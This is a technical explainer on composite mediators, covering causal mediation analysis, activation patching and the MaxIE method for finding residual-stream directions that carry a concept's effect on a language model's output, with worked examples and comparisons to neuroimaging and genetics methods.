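# Composite mediators as a way to find residual-stream directions that carry a concept's effect on a language model's output

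## Background: the residual stream, concept directions and mediation

A composite mediator is a weighted sum of many measured variables, treated as a single variable in a causal analysis. The analyst chooses the weights so that as much of a cause's effect on an outcome as possible appears to pass through the sum. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, the part of statistics that studies the routes by which a cause produces its effect.

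The composite mediator method suits language models because a researcher can switch a concept on or off in a prompt (the cause, or exposure, A), measure the score the model gives to some next word (the outcome, Y), and record the thousands of numbers the model computes in between. A weighted sum of those numbers defines one direction in the space they span. If the method works, the concept acts on the output along that direction. Whether it works depends on how the model computes and on what it means for an effect to pass through a direction.

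### The residual stream

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each token position then has its own running vector, which the layers change only by adding to it. Interpretability researchers call these running vectors the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Each vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

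Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and on each earlier one, takes a linear projection of the vectors there, and adds the weighted mixture to the current vector. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything about the Colosseum that affects the next word has to travel by attention to the last position, "in". The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small feed-forward network that handles each position alone. For one position, then:

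x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, x is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The activation vector is x at one chosen layer and position, and its coordinates are the candidate mediators.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits, such as "Paris" minus "Rome", is a convenient outcome to measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust it more than any other measure they discuss in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference, and apart from a rescaling step (layer normalisation), the difference is a linear function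 of the final residual vector. Probabilities are harder to interpret because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The logit difference can still mislead, because an intervention that merely damages the model can improve it by pushing the model away from a confident wrong answer.

The linearity that Elhage and colleagues stress in the residual stream covers only the projections and additions. Attention weights come from a softmax and MLPs apply a nonlinear function, so changing x early in the network can have an effect on Y that is far from proportional to the size of the change.

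### Concepts as directions

A model represents a concept as a direction if the concept's presence adds a multiple of some fixed vector to x. In older word embeddings, for example, adding a fixed male-to-female vector to the vector for "king" gives approximately the vector for "queen", and adding it to the vector for "man" gives approximately the vector for "woman".

Such a vector need not line up with a single coordinate of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior, so the individual coordinates have no special status.

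As a toy example, suppose that x has two coordinates, that the concept "cat" adds (1, 0) and that "happy" adds (1, 1). A text about a happy cat then gives x = (2, 1). Both concepts increase the first coordinate, so it is a poor measure of either on its own. The weighted sum with weights (1, −1) isolates "cat" because it equals 1 for a cat, happy or not, and 0 for happiness without a cat.

The weights that measure "cat", (1, −1), differ from the vector that "cat" adds, (1, 0). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls the first a probe vector and the second a representation vector. For a clean measurement, a concept's probe vector must be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of the *other* concepts, but representation vectors may overlap a good deal with one another. The weights of a composite mediator form a vector for measuring a concept,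 called a reading direction (w). To change the concept inside the model, a researcher has to add a vector to x. This vector is called a writing direction, and it may differ from w.

Garg and colleagues also prove that if at most k out of m concepts are present in any one text, on the order of k² log m coordinates are enough to measure every concept linearly with small error. They prove a nearly matching lower bound. Because m enters only through its logarithm, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. Nonlinear decoding needs fewer coordinates, roughly k log(m/k).

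Actual models partly fit this picture. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found linear directions for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude of places, and others that found days of the week arranged in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all concepts are linear directions "almost certainly false" for transformers, but says that some are close to linear over a useful range. Whether a concept appears linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

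Lee and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often conflate. The first is that a linear formula can recover a concept from x, and the second is that the model's later computation uses the concept as it appears in x. A probe (a classifier fitted to activations) can support only the first claim. Mediation analysis addresses the second, which is a causal claim.

### Direct and indirect effects

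*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through aspirin (the mediator, M).

Let A = 1 mean that a patient takes the drug and A = 0 that the patient does not. M(1) is the amount of aspirin that the patient would take with the drug, and M(0) the amount without it. Y(1, M(0)) is then the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but only as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without it. With E for the average over patients, the definitions are:

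- **Total effect:** E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- **Natural direct effect:** E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
- **Natural indirect effect:** E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

To measure the direct effect, we give the drug but keep aspirin intake at what it would have been without the drug. To measure the indirect effect, we withhold the drug and change only aspirin intake.

Suppose 20% of patients take aspirin if they don't get the drug, and 60% do if they get it. Also suppose aspirin raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, and the drug raises it by 20 points whether or not the patient takes aspirin. The drug's indirect effect, through aspirin, is (0.6 − 0.2) × 10 = 4 points, its direct effect is 20, and its total effect is 24.

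The two parts add up here because the two routes do not interact. Pearl shows that they always add up in linear models but may not in other models. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only if given a drug, and the drug helps only when taken with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero. The drug still cures the patient, but the whole effect comes from its interaction with aspirin, which neither definition captures.

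The awkward term is Y(0, M(1)): the outcome for an untreated patient who takes the aspirin that he or she *would have taken* under treatment. To observe it, one would have to test the same patient with and without the drug, and an ordinary trial cannot do that even if it randomises perfectly. Studies of people have to infer the term from other quantities. When nothing confounds the relationships among the variables, the natural indirect effect equals

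Σ E[Y | A = 0, M = m] × ( P(M = m | A = 1) − P(M = m | A = 0) ),

where the sum runs over the possible values m of the mediator. A study can estimate everything in this formula. It takes the relation between mediator and outcome among the untreated and applies it to the shift that the exposure produces in the mediator.

The assumption that nothing confounds has several parts. After adjustment for measured background variables, no remaining variable may influence any two of the exposure, the mediator and the outcome. The variables used to adjust for confounding between mediator and outcome must also not be consequences of the exposure. Randomising the drug prevents confounding of the exposure, but the mediator and outcome can still be confounded. For example, people in poor health may take more aspirin and also recover less often, which would make aspirin look harmful when its takers are compared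 with everyone else. If the drug also causes insomnia, and insomnia affects both aspirin use and recovery, measuring the insomnia is not in general enough to correct the estimate. Inside a network, earlier activations that feed both x and the output can cause the same problems.

### Activation patching

In a language model, the missing term can be measured, because a researcher can run the same prompt as often as necessary and overwrite any internal number during the run. This technique is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. Let A = 0 stand for the Colosseum and A = 1 for the Louvre, and let Y be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The mediator is the whole activation vector x at one layer, at the last token of the landmark's name.

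1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save x. This is M(1).
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record the outcome, Y(0, M(0)).
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen layer and position, overwrite x with the saved vector and let the rest of the run proceed. The outcome is Y(0, M(1)).
4. Subtract the outcome of step 2 from the outcome of step 3.

If the Colosseum prompt gave −4, the Louvre prompt +4 and the patched run +2 (again, invented numbers), the total effect would be 8 and the indirect effect through x would be 6. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, likewise uses three forward passes and describes patching as an application of causal mediation analysis.

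The difference in step 4 is the natural indirect effect for this pair of prompts, because the researcher has measured both terms in the definition. No hidden common cause can bias it, because the researcher sets the mediator directly and every activation that does not depend on x keeps its value from the Colosseum run. Averaging over many pairs gives the effect for that collection of prompts, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn against generalizing the result to other prompts.

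The effect of patching one position depends on the layer. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only in the vector at one position if the two landmark names have the same number of tokens and differ in only one of them. Patching that vector then reproduces the total effect exactly. A few layers later, attention has copied some of the difference to other positions, and a patch at the landmark misses that part. A small indirect effect at one position may therefore only mean that the information has moved to other positions.

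The experiment can also run the other way, with the Colosseum's activations inserted into the Louvre run. That measures E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]. If the Louvre prompt is the "clean" one, meaning the one that produces the behaviour of interest, practitioners call the four steps above denoising and the reverse noising. For the patient whom the drug helps only together with aspirin, the first version gives 0 and the reverse gives 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two differ by exactly the interaction between the mediator and the routes around it. They follow a convention that calls the noising quantity the "natural indirect effect" and the one Pearl defined the "pure" indirect effect. This report follows Pearl's usage.

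### From Pearl's definitions to a catalogue of mediators

Researchers had intervened inside neural networks before 2020, but without a common measure of what a component contributes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) supplied one in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* by applying the 2001 definitions to gender bias in GPT-2, an early family of transformer language models. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of about 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. Their outcome was the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", which rose from 0.14 to 13.1, a proportional increase of about 93. The logarithm of this ratio equals the logit difference, which rises from about −2.0 to 2.6, a total effect of roughly 4.6. The paper does not make this conversion.

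They then patched neurons and attention heads, one at a time and in groups. On a set of sentences about pairs of occupations, patching ten of the 144 heads in the small GPT-2 model matched the effect of patching all of them. On 2,873 prompts of the nurse type, patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them.

In the small model, however, the separate indirect effects of individual neurons summed to only 4.0, while patching all of them at once gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues interpret this gap as synergy among neurons. Much of it may come from measuring effects as ratios, because effects that add in logits multiply in ratios. The logarithm of 113.3 (the joint effect plus 1) is about 4.7, close to the sum of 4.0. This check is rough because it takes the logarithm of an average, and it does not close the gap in every model. For the large GPT-2 model, the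 sum is 2.1 and the logarithm is 4.6. Either way, ranking coordinates one by one is a poor guide to their joint effect.

For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is highly nonlinear. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* attributes this to the prompts in that experiment, which differed only in "she" versus "he", so the activations changed too little for the interaction to have much effect. The effects may not sum as closely for a concept that changes the prompt more.

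By 2026 the indirect effect had become a standard measure. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field of interpretability by the type of mediator each study uses. Whole layers are few and easy to test, but they explain little, because all information has to pass through a layer and replacing its output at every position has the same effect as changing the prompt. Single neurons (which in this survey include single coordinates of the residual stream) and attention heads are finer, and researchers can still test them one by one. However, a typical neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

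Directions that combine several coordinates tend to be easier to interpret than single coordinates and to allow more precise control of the model's behaviour. There are infinitely many of them, so nobody can patch and compare them all, and a search needs a criterion to optimise. Mueller and colleagues caution that an optimised direction may be less faithful to what the model itself computes. The composite mediator is a direction optimised for the size of the indirect effect in a linear model.

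## A linear model with the concept as cause and activations as mediators

Finding the direction with the largest indirect effect requires a formula for the indirect effect of any direction. Two linear equations are enough to derive it. They are the standard equations for a single mediator, with a vector of activations replacing the mediator.

### The two equations

Suppose a researcher has thousands of differently worded prompts about landmarks, some in Paris (A = 1) and some in Rome (A = 0). The outcome Y is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and x is the activation vector at one chosen layer and position. Measuring every variable as a deviation from its average across prompts removes the constants, which leaves

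x = aA + u

Y = cA + b·x + e

The product b·x multiplies matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds up the results. In a language model the symbols stand for the following:

- a, the shift vector, is the average difference in x between Paris prompts and Rome prompts, with one number per coordinate.
- u is everything else that moves x from prompt to prompt, such as the wording or the fame of the landmark. Its covariance matrix is Σ (from here on a matrix, no longer a summation sign). The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show which coordinates rise and fall together.
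- b, the slope vector, is the change in the logit difference per unit change in each coordinate, with the other coordinates and A held fixed.
- c is the direct effect, the part of the concept's effect that goes around x, for instance through copies of the information at other positions.
- e is the remainder. A language model computes the same logits every time it runs on the same prompt, so e isn't measurement noise. It contains what other positions contribute to Y and whatever a straight line gets wrong.

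The derivations below require u to be unrelated to A, and e to be unrelated to both A and u. This is the linear form of the no-confounding assumption.

By Pearl's definition, the joint indirect effect is the change in Y when x shifts by a while A stays at 0. In the second equation, that change is

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₚbₚ

where p is the number of coordinates. Putting the first equation into the second gives Y = (c + a·b)A + b·u + e, so the total effect is c + a·b.

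Chén, Crainiceanu and colleagues (2015), in *High-dimensional Multivariate Mediation with Application to Neuroimaging Data*, use the same sum for brain scans, where p can reach hundreds of thousands. They warn that the linear framework is inappropriate if the exposure interacts with a mediator. In a language model, this would mean b differs between prompts with and without the concept.

### One composite in place of the vector

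Now replace the vector with a single number, M = w·x, and fit the same two regressions with M as the only mediator.

The exposure's path to M is easy. Since M = (w·a)A + w·u, switching the concept on raises M by w·a on average.

The path from M to the outcome is the slope of Y on M with A held fixed. Once A is fixed, M varies only through w·u, and Y varies only through b·u + e. A least-squares slope is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the predictor. The covariance is w·Σb and the variance is w·Σw, so the slope is (w·Σb)/(w·Σw). Multiplying the two paths gives the composite indirect effect:

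h(w) = (w·a)(w·Σb) / (w·Σw)

Zihuai He (2026), in *Learning the Optimal Composite Mediator*, derives this formula from the two regressions in sample data and maximises it exactly, without a numerical search. Doubling w doubles both factors in the numerator and quadruples the denominator, so h(w) depends only on the direction of w. Reversing w changes the sign of both paths, so their product stays the same.

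Among prompts with the same A, a one-unit increase in M comes with an average change of Σw/(w·Σw) in the activations x. The slope in this formula is the dot product of b with that vector. The vector usually points in a different direction from w, so the slope is not the change in Y that would follow from pushing x along w. Anything that rises and falls with M across prompts therefore counts towards M's effect.

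### A two-coordinate example

As an example with invented numbers, let a = (1, 2), b = (1, 0) and c = 1, and let each coordinate have a residual variance of 2, with a covariance of 1 between them. The concept moves the second coordinate twice as far as the first, but only the first affects the output. The joint indirect effect is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 and the total effect is 2, so half the effect passes through x.

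Take w = (1, 1). The concept raises M by w·a = 1 + 2 = 3. Multiplying Σ by b gives (2, 1), so w·Σb = 3. Multiplying Σ by w gives (3, 3), so w·Σw = 6. The slope is 3/6 = 0.5 and h(w) is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The same steps give the other rows:

| Weights w | Shift in M (w·a) | Slope of Y on M | h(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

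The second row shows that the indirect effect can fail to identify the coordinate that drives the output. Overwriting the second coordinate would not change the output, because its slope in b is zero. Its indirect effect is still 1, the same as the first coordinate's, because prompts with a high second coordinate tend to have a high first one too.

The indirect effect in the third row, 1.5, is larger than the joint indirect effect and is the largest that any weights can achieve here. The composite (1, 1) is therefore the concordant composite, and (1, −1), which has the most negative indirect effect, is the suppression composite. Their indirect effects add up to 1. A researcher who used only the composite (1, 1) would estimate the direct effect as 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, when it is really 1, and would report that the vector mediates 75% of the effect when it carries 50%.

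### Components that follow the variance

Most of the methods that looked for weights before 2026 optimised something other than h(w). The simplest of them uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Zhao, Lindquist and Caffo (2018), in *Sparse Principal Component based High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis*, set out the version that Huang and Pan proposed in 2016:

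1. Regress each mediator on the exposure and keep the residuals, which estimate u.
2. Find the principal components of the residuals. These are the eigenvectors of Σ, the vectors that Σ stretches without turning.
3. Treat each component as a single mediator and run the two regressions on it. Keep as many components as it takes to account for a chosen share of the variance.

When choosing the weights, the analyst uses the exposure only to subtract its effect and doesn't use the outcome at all. But the resulting composites are uncorrelated once the exposure is fixed, so their effects can be added without double counting. If φ is a component of unit length, the variances in the formula cancel and h(φ) = (φ·a)(φ·b). These products sum to a·b over all p components.

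In the example, the components point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with effects of 1.5 and −0.5. The leading component is the best composite only because of the numbers chosen. If the concept had shifted the activations by (1, −1) instead, the components would be the same, but the leading one would have no indirect effect, since φ·a would be zero. The same could easily happen in a language model, where the directions in which x varies most across prompts may reflect subject matter or sentence length. A concept that moves x only a little could act through a component that the analyst has discarded.

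Zhao and colleagues add a step that sets many of the weights to zero, so that each component involves fewer brain regions and is easier to interpret. (The name "principal component mediation analysis" now also belongs to a different, likelihood-based method for several exposures, from Zhao (2024), in *Mediation Analysis with Multiple Exposures and Multiple Mediators*.)

### Directions of mediation

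Chén and colleagues wanted weights that depend on both paths. They used brain scans of people who received painful heat on the forearm and then rated the pain, and looked for patterns of brain activity that link the temperature to the rating. Their first "direction of mediation" is the unit-length w that gives the two-regression model the highest likelihood. If the errors are normally distributed, this w minimises the squared error in predicting M from A plus the squared error in predicting Y from A and M, each divided by its error variance. The second direction maximises the same likelihood among vectors at right angles to the first, and so on.

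A model can fit well even when the indirect effect is small. Once the regression coefficients take their best values, the error in M is w·u, and the error in Y is the part of b·u + e that w·u can't explain. Neither error depends on the shift vector a. In the example, the concept could therefore move the second coordinate by 20 instead of 2 without changing the exact maximiser of the likelihood. This conflicts with the stated aim of finding components that the treatment predicts.

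Another problem is that Chén and colleagues fit a separate pair of regressions for each direction. This is safe if the composites are uncorrelated, but having weight vectors at right angles doesn't guarantee that. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their separate effects sum to 2 when the joint effect is 1. Principal components avoid the problem because their weight vectors are at right angles and their composites are uncorrelated.

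Zihuai He compared directions of mediation with direct maximisation of h(w) on simulated data. With 20 mediators and 500 observations, directions of mediation gave an average indirect effect of 0.12 when the two paths were unrelated, while direct maximisation gave 0.86. When the paths were identical, both methods gave 0.80. Because the methods were scored by h(w), direct maximisation could not do worse, so the useful result is the size of the gap. The simulations generated the exposure from the mediators rather than the mediators from the exposure, so they test optimisation more than causal inference.

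In *Multiple brain networks mediating stimulus-pain relationships in humans*, Geuter, Losin and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to scans from eight heat-pain studies with 284 participants. They fitted the patterns on seven of the studies (209 people) and held out the largest (75 people) for testing. The first ten of thirty patterns accounted for 99.1% of the total absolute indirect effect. In four of those ten, the pattern's score rose with temperature, but at a given temperature a higher score went with *less* reported pain. Geuter and colleagues suggest that such patterns may reflect the brain's regulation of pain. These four are suppression composites, and a search for the single largest positive effect would have missed them. The researchers also combined all ten patterns into one, weighting each by its indirect effect.

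Geuter and colleagues say that each of their patterns maximises the indirect effect, whereas Chén and colleagues used the likelihood. This appears to contradict Zihuai He's statement that nobody had previously tried to optimise the product of the two paths directly, although the exact solution does seem new.

### Maximising the proportion mediated

Another method from before 2026 is even closer to h(w). Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A new multiple-mediator model maximally uncovering the mediation pathway*, choose w to maximise the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. The total effect doesn't depend on w, so this should amount to maximising h(w). They also penalise the sum of absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero.

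Their objective differs from h(w) because they fix the total variance of the composite at 1 and then treat the slope as proportional to w·Σb. The true slope is w·Σb divided by the residual variance, w·Σw, which still changes with w when the total variance is fixed. Without the penalty, then, they maximise (w·a)(w·Σb) divided by the total variance of M. In the example, with the concept present in half the prompts, this gives weights of about (1, 0.6) and an indirect effect of 1.46 instead of 1.5. This discrepancy is small, but it grows when the exposure accounts for most of the variation in the composite. That can easily happen with carefully matched prompts, which differ in little besides the concept.

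Lee, Chen and colleagues applied the method to 37,441 participants aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Age was the exposure and a general score from several cognitive tests was the outcome. The candidate mediators were the condition of 40 white-matter tracts (bundles of nerve fibres) and the thickness of 68 regions of the cortex. The chosen composite used 30 tracts and no cortical regions and accounted for 96.93% of the age-related decline in cognition.

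Several checks suggest that overfitting doesn't explain the high proportion mediated. When the researchers chose the weights on 10,000 participants and evaluated them on the rest, 200 times over, the median proportion was 92%. Cortical thickness alone gave 9.45%, so the method doesn't produce a high figure from any set of variables. But a method that selects individual mediators reached 92.96% on the same data, so maximisation added about four percentage points.

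The share that really passes through white matter may be lower than 97%. Other parts of the body also change with age, and any change that accompanies white matter deterioration and also affects cognition would add to the composite's share. The maximisation can also inflate the figure, as it turned 50% into 75% in the example. Lee, Chen and colleagues tested for inflation with simulated data in which the true proportion was zero or about one half, and found almost none. But in the simulations with real mediation, every mediator had the same relation to the exposure and the same relation to the outcome. The largest possible h(w) then equals a·b, so the maximisation cannot inflate the proportion. Inflation is a concern when the coordinates that the exposure moves most are not the ones that matter most to the outcome.

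### Why not select individual coordinates?

A larger body of work is about finding the individual mediators for which aⱼbⱼ, the jth term of the joint indirect effect, isn't zero, without combining them into a composite. Osarfo, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *CHIMA*. The analyst first screens the candidates one at a time and keeps a manageable number, often those most strongly associated with the outcome. The analyst then estimates the slopes of the remaining candidates using a regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and selects a mediator if both of its paths are statistically significant.

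This makes sense in genetics, where each candidate is a physical thing a biologist can study. It also works when candidates far outnumber observations, provided that only a few candidates matter. Zhou, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Estimation and inference for the indirect effect in high-dimensional linear mediation models*, need that assumption even though they estimate only the sum a·b and don't identify individual mediators.

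When candidates are screened one at a time, an irrelevant mediator can look important because it is correlated with a real one, and may displace the real one. Osarfo and colleagues replace this screening step with one that considers all the candidates together. The penalised regression can have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues note that the lasso, a common penalty, tends to pick at random among predictors that carry nearly the same information.

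Results can therefore depend heavily on the method. *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies* (Lin, 2026) applied four selection methods to data from 2,366 people in Taiwan. The exposure was body mass index, the outcome was fasting glucose, and the candidate mediators were about 860,000 DNA sites that can carry a chemical mark. The methods chose seven, three, two and one of these sites, and only one site appeared in all four lists.

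Selection also does badly when many mediators each contribute a little. *Methods for mediation analysis with high-dimensional DNA methylation data* (Clark-Boucher, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) simulated 2,000 candidates, of which 20 were real mediators. With 2,500 observations and a fairly strong signal, the best method found 45% of the real mediators on average. In a harder version, where every candidate had some effect, the signal was weaker and there were 1,000 observations, the best method found 9% of the mediators with the largest effects.

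The residual stream is likely to resemble the harder version. Later layers multiply x by large matrices that mix all its coordinates, so there is little reason to expect most entries of b to be zero. Clark-Boucher and colleagues caution that aⱼbⱼ is not in general the causal effect through mediator j, for instance when some mediators influence others. But the coordinates of one activation vector can't influence each other, because the model computes them at the same step. In the linear model, aⱼbⱼ is the effect a researcher would measure by patching coordinate j.

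But the coordinates themselves are arbitrary, as the rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues shows. Rotating the example by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The network's computation is unchanged, but the two terms aⱼbⱼ change from 1 and 0 to 1.5 and −0.5, so a perfect selection method would select two active mediators instead of one. More data wouldn't help, because both answers are correct for their own coordinates.

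The joint indirect effect a·b is 1 in both coordinate systems, and h(w) stays the same if w is rotated too. The penalty that Lee, Chen and colleagues place on the weights can change, because a direction with one nonzero weight in the old coordinates can have two in the new ones. For the residual stream, their objective would be better without this penalty.

Selection suits MLP neurons and attention heads better than the residual stream. The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes, and which neurons carry the effect doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates. The same is true of attention heads, because each computes its own attention weights. The shortage of data that motivates selection is also less of a problem in the residual stream, because researchers who want more observations than coordinates can usually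 write more prompts.

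## Computing the composite with the largest indirect effect

The composite indirect effect h(w) is neither convex nor concave in w, so a search that only moves uphill could in principle stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one. Since only the direction of w matters, Zihuai He's method, MaxIE (March 2026), restates the problem in terms of angles and solves it exactly.

### Halving an angle

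For any two weight vectors v and w, the number v·Σw is the covariance of the composites v·x and w·x among prompts with the same A. MaxIE uses this number in place of the ordinary dot product to define lengths and angles:

- The length of w, written |w|, is √(w·Σw). This is the standard deviation of the composite w·x among prompts with the same A.
- The cosine of the angle between v and w is the correlation between their composites among those prompts.

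Now let d = Σ⁻¹a. Since Σd = a, the shift w·a equals w·Σd, and the formula for the composite indirect effect becomes

h(w) = (w·Σd)(w·Σb) / (w·Σw) = |d| |b| cos(w, d) cos(w, b)

The factor |d| |b| measures the strength of the two paths and doesn't depend on w, so the w with the largest indirect effect is the one that maximizes the product of the two cosines.

Of all composites, d·x best separates prompts with the concept from prompts without it, relative to its spread within each group. The composite b·x is the best linear predictor of the outcome at a given value of A. A good mediator must both separate the prompts and predict the outcome, so w must be a compromise between d and b.

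The best compromise lies in the plane that contains d and b. A component of w at right angles to both would increase the variance in the denominator and leave the numerator alone. Within the plane, let φ (from here on an angle) be the angle between d and b, and let θ be the angle from d to w. Then

cos θ cos(φ − θ) = ½[cos φ + cos(2θ − φ)]

which is largest when θ is half of φ. The best w therefore bisects the angle between d and b:

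w = d/|d| + b/|b|

h(w) = |d| |b| (1 + cos φ)/2 = ½(|d| |b| + a·b)

The last step holds because d·Σb = a·b, so that cos φ = a·b/(|d| |b|).

In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, a = (1, 2), b = (1, 0), and solving Σd = a gives d = (0, 1). Because the two coordinates have a residual correlation of ½, the angle φ between d and b is 60 degrees under the inner product defined by Σ, rather than the ordinary 90 degrees. Both vectors have length √2 under the same inner product. The best weights are therefore proportional to (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1), and the indirect effect is ½(2 + 1) = 1.5, as in that section's table.

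Reversing the sign of Y gives the suppression composite. This reverses b, so the same argument leads to w = d/|d| − b/|b|, which has an indirect effect of ½(a·b − |d| |b|) on the original outcome. In the example, w is (−1, 1) and the effect is −0.5. The indirect effects of the two composites always add up to a·b. Unless d and b point in the same or opposite directions, one composite has a positive effect and the other a negative one.

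Mathematicians have known the same maximum since 1974 as Buzano's inequality, which limits the product of two dot products that share a vector. Lara Benitez (2026), in *A Sharp Norm Inequality and Buzano's Inequality via Determinants*, proves it without angles, which provides an independent check on MaxIE. The proof looks for the smallest C that keeps C|w|² − (w·Σd)(w·Σb) from ever being negative. In the notation used here, the candidates for C are the roots of

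C² − (a·b)C − ¼(|d|² |b|² − (a·b)²) = 0

The larger root is MaxIE's maximum and the smaller one is the effect of the suppression composite.

Lara Benitez also works out a special case in which the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the concept shifts just one of them by 1, and every coordinate has a slope of 1. The joint indirect effect is then 1, but the largest composite effect is (1 + √p)/2, where p is the number of coordinates. For a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, that is 32.5.

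### The algorithm

With data from n prompts, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Record A, x and Y for each prompt and subtract the averages.
2. Regress each coordinate of x on A. The slopes estimate a, and the covariance matrix of the residuals estimates Σ.
3. Compute the covariance of each residual coordinate with Y. In the linear model this vector is Σb. Call it s.
4. Solve the linear systems Σd = a and Σb = s.
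5. Compute |d| = √(a·d), |b| = √(s·b) and cos φ = a·b/(|d| |b|).
6. Add d/|d| and b/|b| to get the concordant composite, or subtract them to get the suppression composite.

The solution b in step 4 is the slope vector from an ordinary least squares regression of Y on x and A. MaxIE therefore requires one regression and the solution of one more linear system with the same matrix.

Zihuai He estimates that the computation takes about np + p³/3 multiplications, most of them for factorising Σ, and says that this matches ordinary least squares. The count leaves out forming Σ, which takes about np² multiplications and is the largest part of the computation when prompts outnumber coordinates. Least squares requires the same step. With 4,096 coordinates and 20,000 prompts, forming Σ takes about 3 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds.

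The algorithm also needs only totals such as a, s and Σ, not the individual records. Zihuai He has in mind biobanks that can share totals but not patient data. With a language model, a researcher can accumulate the totals batch by batch and discard the activations.

In a timing test with 1,000 observations and 100 mediators, MaxIE took 9 milliseconds on one processor core. A general-purpose optimiser with ten restarts took almost two seconds and reached the same average indirect effect, 1.09. This agreement was to be expected because h(w) is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in w (a generalised Rayleigh quotient). Every local maximum of such a ratio is also a global maximum, so the lack of convexity slows a search without making it less accurate.

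Zihuai He's *optmed* package implements the method in R and Python. One function returns both composites, and another runs the significance test. The package also includes MaxCor, which instead maximises the product of the composite's correlation with the exposure and the exposure-adjusted composite's correlation with the outcome. This product doesn't depend on the units of measurement.

### Performance on simulated data

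To compare MaxIE with other ways of choosing weights, Zihuai He simulated candidate mediators in which neighbouring coordinates have a correlation of 0.75. A sparse set of coefficients then produces the exposure from x, and another sparse set produces the outcome from x and the exposure. Four scenarios differ in how far the two sets overlap. These are the average values of h(w) over 20 datasets, with n = 1,000 and p = 100:

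| Coefficients | MaxIE | Directions of mediation | Weights that predict only the outcome | Weights that predict only the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 25% overlap | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 50% overlap | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Identical | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The directions of mediation method of Chén and colleagues shows the same pattern as with 20 mediators. Its estimated effects averaged −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.74, so single datasets often gave large effects of either sign. Zihuai He attributes the failure to an iterative algorithm that converges unpredictably, but the likelihood criterion would also explain it. Zihuai He reimplemented the version of the algorithm by Clark-Boucher and colleagues, who had left the method out of their own simulations because it estimates a different quantity from its competitors.

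The last column estimates the joint indirect effect, because the weights that best predict the exposure from x are proportional to d, and putting w = d into the formula gives h(d) = a·b. For unrelated coefficients the joint effect is about zero, but MaxIE still returns a composite with an effect of 0.92.

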